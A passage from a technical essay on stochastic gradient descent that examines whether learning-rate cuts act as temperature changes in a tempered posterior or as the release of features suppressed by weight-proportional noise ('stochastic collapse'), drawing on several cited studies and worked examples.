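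A difference in temperature probably doesn't explain the missing hexagon. If the noise were isotropic, these settings would match a posterior with nβ = 8,000/c, where c is the noise variance per weight. With losses this small, c is unlikely to exceed 5, so nβ would be at least 1,600. In that range the second pentagon has a lower free energy than the first, which fits the last drop. But the hexagon would still be more than 100 million times as probable as either pentagon, so the runs settled in a phase they could reach rather than the most probable one.

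The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, proposed by Chen and colleagues, is that each drop in the loss during training has a matching posterior transition. It requires only that the two free energies cross at some sample size n, which need not be near the size of the training set. If the constants are small, they cross whenever the loss falls and λ rises, so most of the support for the hypothesis comes from λ having risen with every drop. The estimates of λ are rough, and some were negative for the most degenerate polygons, which is impossible for a true λ. Chen and colleagues still consider the order of the estimates correct. In the two inconclusive cases, the predicted crossing is at such a small n that slight changes in λ or the constants could remove it.

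The hypothesis also concerns sample size rather than temperature. Repeating the runs with a cut in η would take little compute. If a barrier separates the pentagon from the hexagon, the cut would make the unobserved switch between them even less likely.

### Finding the signal before cooling

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and Biroli (2022), in *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems*, asked when a run should start to decay its learning rate. In their models, the weights form a vector of fixed length in N dimensions, and the loss contains a target vector, the signal, hidden among random terms. The noise is isotropic and constant, so there is an exact effective temperature, proportional to η.

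At the start, the weights have almost no overlap with the signal. In the simpler of the two models, a constant rate η₀ finds it after a time of about

log N / (2η₀κ)

where κ measures how far the signal stands out from the random terms. With N = 3,000, η₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the search takes about 80 units of time. If η instead falls as t^(−0.8) from the beginning, it takes at least a million. The search needs a certain sum of learning rates, and under this schedule the sum grows only as t^0.2.

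The second model's loss is much rougher, and its number of critical points grows exponentially with N. At a constant learning rate, the run stays trapped at a high loss for a long time, and then its overlap with the signal suddenly jumps. When d'Ascoli and colleagues started the decay before this jump, the loss fell at first but the overlap did not rise. The run then stayed stuck past the time when a constant-rate run would have found the signal. When they started the decay after the jump, the loss fell further and the overlap rose.

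The early drop in loss is an example of reading (a), because the fluctuations shrank around a poor solution and the network learned nothing. The later improvement also comes mostly from reduced noise, because the run has already entered the right basin. The model has an exact temperature, but cooling it early prevents the phase change.

The same pattern appeared with SGD in a small neural network. A student network with two hidden units was trained to imitate a teacher network of the same size, using 10,000 examples with 500 inputs each and one example per step. If the learning rate began to decay before a certain time, the error stayed high, but if it began later, the student came close to matching the teacher.

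*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a related theoretical result, in which SGD learns a weak feature shared by many examples when the learning rate is large, but leaves the feature near its initial value when the rate is small. The result assumes that prediction errors on examples with a stronger feature never shrink to zero, so the gradient noise persists. Cutting the learning rate early could therefore prevent some learning permanently, and the loss curve just after the cut would not show this.

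### Noise that holds a weight at zero

In those cases the network learns the new feature while the learning rate is still high. Cutting the rate can let the network learn something new only if noise had been suppressing it, and gradient noise can do this when it is proportional to the weight.

Let w > 0 be a weight that switches on a useful feature. At w = 0 the feature is off, and suppose that no example then produces a gradient for w. Close to zero, the average gradient and its random part are both proportional to w. If the average update increases w by a fraction ημ, and the gradients of single examples have variance s²w², one step of SGD is

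w ← w × (1 + ημ + (ηs/√B) × z)

where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Taking the logarithm and keeping terms up to second order, the average change in log w per step is

η × (μ − ηs²/(2B))

The negative term appears because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A weight that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its original size. The feature therefore grows only if η is below the critical learning rate

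η_c = 2Bμ/s²

With μ = 0.01, B = 32 and s² = 4, η_c is 0.16. At η = 0.3, log w falls by 0.0026 per step on average, so a typical w halves about every 264 steps, even though the average gradient always pushes it up. At η = 0.03, log w rises by 0.00024 per step on average. If we cut η from 0.3 to 0.03 when w is 0.001, w takes about 28,000 steps to reach 1, give or take 7,000.

For most of that time the loss hardly changes, because the feature's effect on the loss is proportional to w² near zero, and w is still only about 0.1 after 19,000 steps. Thermal relaxation lowers the loss fastest just after the cut, so a released feature produces a second drop in loss long after the first.

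The delay also grows with the time the run spent at the high rate. Another 10,000 steps at η = 0.3 lower log w by a further 26, which adds about 108,000 steps to the recovery at η = 0.03. In Luo and colleagues' language models, the length of the first stage had little effect on the drop, which suggests that released features contributed little to it.

η_c is proportional to B, so a larger batch can release the feature just as a smaller η can. The change requires only less noise, not a shorter step, so it could still occur when a larger batch replaces the learning-rate cut, the substitution that counts against one version of reading (c).

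### A distribution with its peak on a hilltop

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, a different team from the one behind the polygon network, work out the long-run distribution for a complete example. The loss is L = ¼(w² − m)², with minima at ±√m and a local maximum at w = 0. The noise has strength ζ|w|, where ζ² plays the role of ηs²/B. The one-dimensional density formula for uneven noise then gives

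ρ(w) ∝ |w|^(2m/ζ² − 2) × exp(−w²/ζ²)

With m = 1, the density at ζ² = 0.5 is zero at w = 0 and peaks at about ±0.71, somewhat inside the two minima. At ζ² = 1.5, it has an infinitely high peak at zero, but most of the probability is still spread over other values of w. When ζ² ≥ 2, the integral of the formula near zero is infinite, and all the probability collects at w = 0. This is the same threshold as η_c.

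No tempered posterior for this loss with a flat prior behaves this way. Under exp(−L/T), the top of the hill is less probable than either minimum at every temperature, and heating only shrinks the difference. The sharp qualitative change as the noise falls past ζ² = 2 therefore comes from how the noise varies with w, not from a trade-off between loss and λ.

### Collapsed neurons in image classifiers

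Real networks contain many places where this could happen. If a hidden neuron outputs zero for zero input, and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, it receives no gradient from any example, so SGD can't revive it. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues call such regions invariant sets, because a run that starts inside one never leaves. Near an invariant set, the noise that pushes the weights away from it shrinks as they get closer, as in the one-weight example. If the noise is strong enough, a run can drift towards the set even if the training loss is higher there. The team calls this stochastic collapse.

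They trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and found large groups of nearly identical neurons in many layers. To measure the effect of the learning rate, they discarded neurons whose weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer and counted neurons as identical if they differed by less than about 10%. Larger learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, which the simple formula for η_c does not predict.

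The team then cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different points in training. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by about 10,000 steps, but runs that stayed at the high rate for longer before the cut ended with higher test accuracy. They also had fewer independent neurons at the time of the cut. The network was therefore still changing while its loss was flat.

The experiment doesn't show that the cut released any neurons, because the team counted independent neurons only at the time of the cut. Improved accuracy could also come from neurons that stayed collapsed. A second count, thousands of steps after the cut, would have tested the second half of the theory.

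For the release itself, Chen, Kunin and colleagues rely on a two-layer linear network that learns from a noisy teacher. The teacher's signal splits into independent components, or modes, each with a strength a. In their equations, the logarithm of the student's estimate of a weak, unlearned mode drifts at the rate

2a − ηζ²

where ζ now sets the noise strength in this model. Let ηζ² be 1.2 before a cut and 0.12 after it, and compare modes with a = 0.5 and a = 0.1. Before the cut the two drifts are −0.2 and −1.0, so noise suppresses both. After the cut they are 0.88 and 0.08. If the high-rate stage lasts 10 units of time, the stronger mode needs only 2.3 units to recover the lost ground, while the weaker one needs 125. A run that stops in between learns the stronger mode only.

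The weak modes in such a model consist mostly of noise in the training data, so leaving them out improves accuracy on new data. A long stage at a high learning rate filters the features, and the cut determines which ones the model learns. This is a concrete version of reading (c), although the model assumes that the modes don't interact and that the gradient noise has a convenient form.

*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the same invariant sets to study networks before they reach any long-run distribution. It points out that SGD and its continuous-time approximation share the flat invariant sets that the derivations above rely on. This matters for applying those derivations to training, where η is not always small.

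### Noise that only slows learning

Features can appear one after another without any help from a cut. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks made only of matrix multiplications. Starting from small weights, such a network pauses near a series of saddle points and learns one mode of its target at a time. With two layers and no noise, a mode of strength a grows according to

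dw/dt = 2(a − w)w

Starting from w = 0.001, a mode with a = 1 is half learned after 3.5 units of time, and one with a = 0.1 after 23. Someone who cut the learning rate shortly before the second mode appeared might credit the cut with a feature the network would have learned anyway.

Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD noise makes the network take longer to learn each mode but doesn't change the order in which it learns them. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it and then fades. Without label noise, SGD eventually settles on the same solution as training without SGD noise. With label noise, the distribution of each mode is close to exp(−L/T), so a temperature describes the end of training reasonably well.

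This seems to conflict with stochastic collapse, where noise can stop a mode altogether. The formula for log w may reconcile the two. At η = 0.03 in the earlier example, noise lowers the growth rate by 19%, and it reverses the growth only above η = 0.16. Corlouer and colleagues derive their equations for small learning rates, where noise would mainly delay growth. This explanation is only a guess, because the two cases also differ in the form of the noise.

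They also cite experiments by Vyas and others (2024) on convolutional networks and transformers that received new examples at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise arrived at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. If this holds for large language models, most of the apparent new learning after a cut is progress that would already have been visible in a lower-noise run. Long high-rate stages would also have little lasting effect in single-pass training, unlike in the image classifiers, which saw the same examples many times.

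### Easy patterns first

The idea that decay changes what a network learns comes largely from work on image classifiers. D'Ascoli and colleagues cite You et al. and a 2019 paper by Li, Wei and Ma for the view that networks learn complex patterns later than easy ones. Chen, Kunin and colleagues describe a related finding by Andriushchenko and others (2023) that long training at a large learning rate keeps SGD at a high loss, where it tends more strongly towards sparse solutions.

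The order of learning is weak evidence about the cause, since linear networks learn strong modes before weak ones at any constant learning rate. A useful control is a run that never cuts its learning rate but reaches the same sum of learning rates over its steps. If the complex pattern appears there at about the same point, the cut only made it easier to see. If it never appears without a cut, noise or step length was preventing the network from learning it. In the full-batch experiment in You et al., the timing of the cut made almost no difference, which suggests that noise mattered more than step length in that network.

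Easy and complex patterns could also be two phases of a tempered posterior, with the complex phase having a lower loss and a larger λ. The order in which the network learns them isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from one based on noise that vanishes at zero. A rise in λ after the cut isn't enough either, because a neuron that starts to contribute again would probably raise λ too.

### A phase diagram for learning rate over batch size

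Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) mapped how the outcome of training depends on η/B, which they treat as a temperature, and on the spread of the initial weights (*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*). Their network had three inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and one output. They trained it to match the outputs of a teacher network of the same shape, updating only the 512 weights between the hidden layers and fixing the rest at the teacher's values. For each setting, they trained 100 networks for 100,000 steps each.

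They found three regions:

| Region | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Low η/B, small initial weights | Test loss as low as about 10⁻⁷ |
| Jammed | Low η/B, large initial weights | Slow change and high loss |
| High-temperature | High η/B | Large fluctuations and high loss |

With the smallest initial weights, the final loss rose steeply near η/B = 1. Park and colleagues compare this rise to a phase transition in a system of finite size. In the jammed region, the initial weights are so large that the hidden units output values close to −1 or 1, where their gradients almost vanish.

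These regions are not phases of a tempered posterior, because a posterior at a given temperature doesn't depend on where a run starts. Here, at the same low η/B, one network learns the task and another stays jammed, depending only on its initial weights. Every run also used B = 4, so the boundary near η/B = 1 is also a boundary near η = 4. It could come from steps too long to be stable rather than from gradient noise. Varying B independently of η would help distinguish the two explanations.

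Each run also kept its learning rate fixed, so the diagram doesn't show what happens when a run crosses a boundary during training. Cutting the learning rate might not bring a high-temperature network into the ordered region. In the hottest runs with small initial weights, the largest eigenvalue of the trained matrix times its transpose reached about a million, several times the largest eigenvalue in the jammed networks at the start of training. Such a network might stay jammed after the cut, even though a network with small initial weights would learn the task if trained at the lower learning rate from the start.

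### Telling a released feature from a temperature transition

The spread of the unused weights could help to distinguish the two explanations. In a posterior, a phase with an unused feature is probable at high temperature because that feature's weights are free to vary, like those of the pentagon's ignored input. Stochastic collapse instead pulls unused weights towards zero or towards those of another neuron. Before the learning rate is cut, the spread would therefore be wide under the posterior explanation and narrow under stochastic collapse.

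A more direct test would keep η high and add a little artificial noise of equal strength in every direction. Under stochastic collapse, this noise would keep pushing the weight away from zero, so its distribution could no longer concentrate there completely. In a temperature transition, the noise would raise the temperature and make the new phase less probable.

Some changes may also go only one way. Corlouer and colleagues cite a result by Wang and Jacot (2023) that SGD noise in deep linear networks can't move the weights from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one, while isotropic noise has some chance of doing so. At equilibrium, a posterior sampler that moves between two phases crosses equally often in each direction. Many runs at one fixed learning rate could test whether SGD does too, by counting how often neurons merge or vanish and how often those changes reverse.
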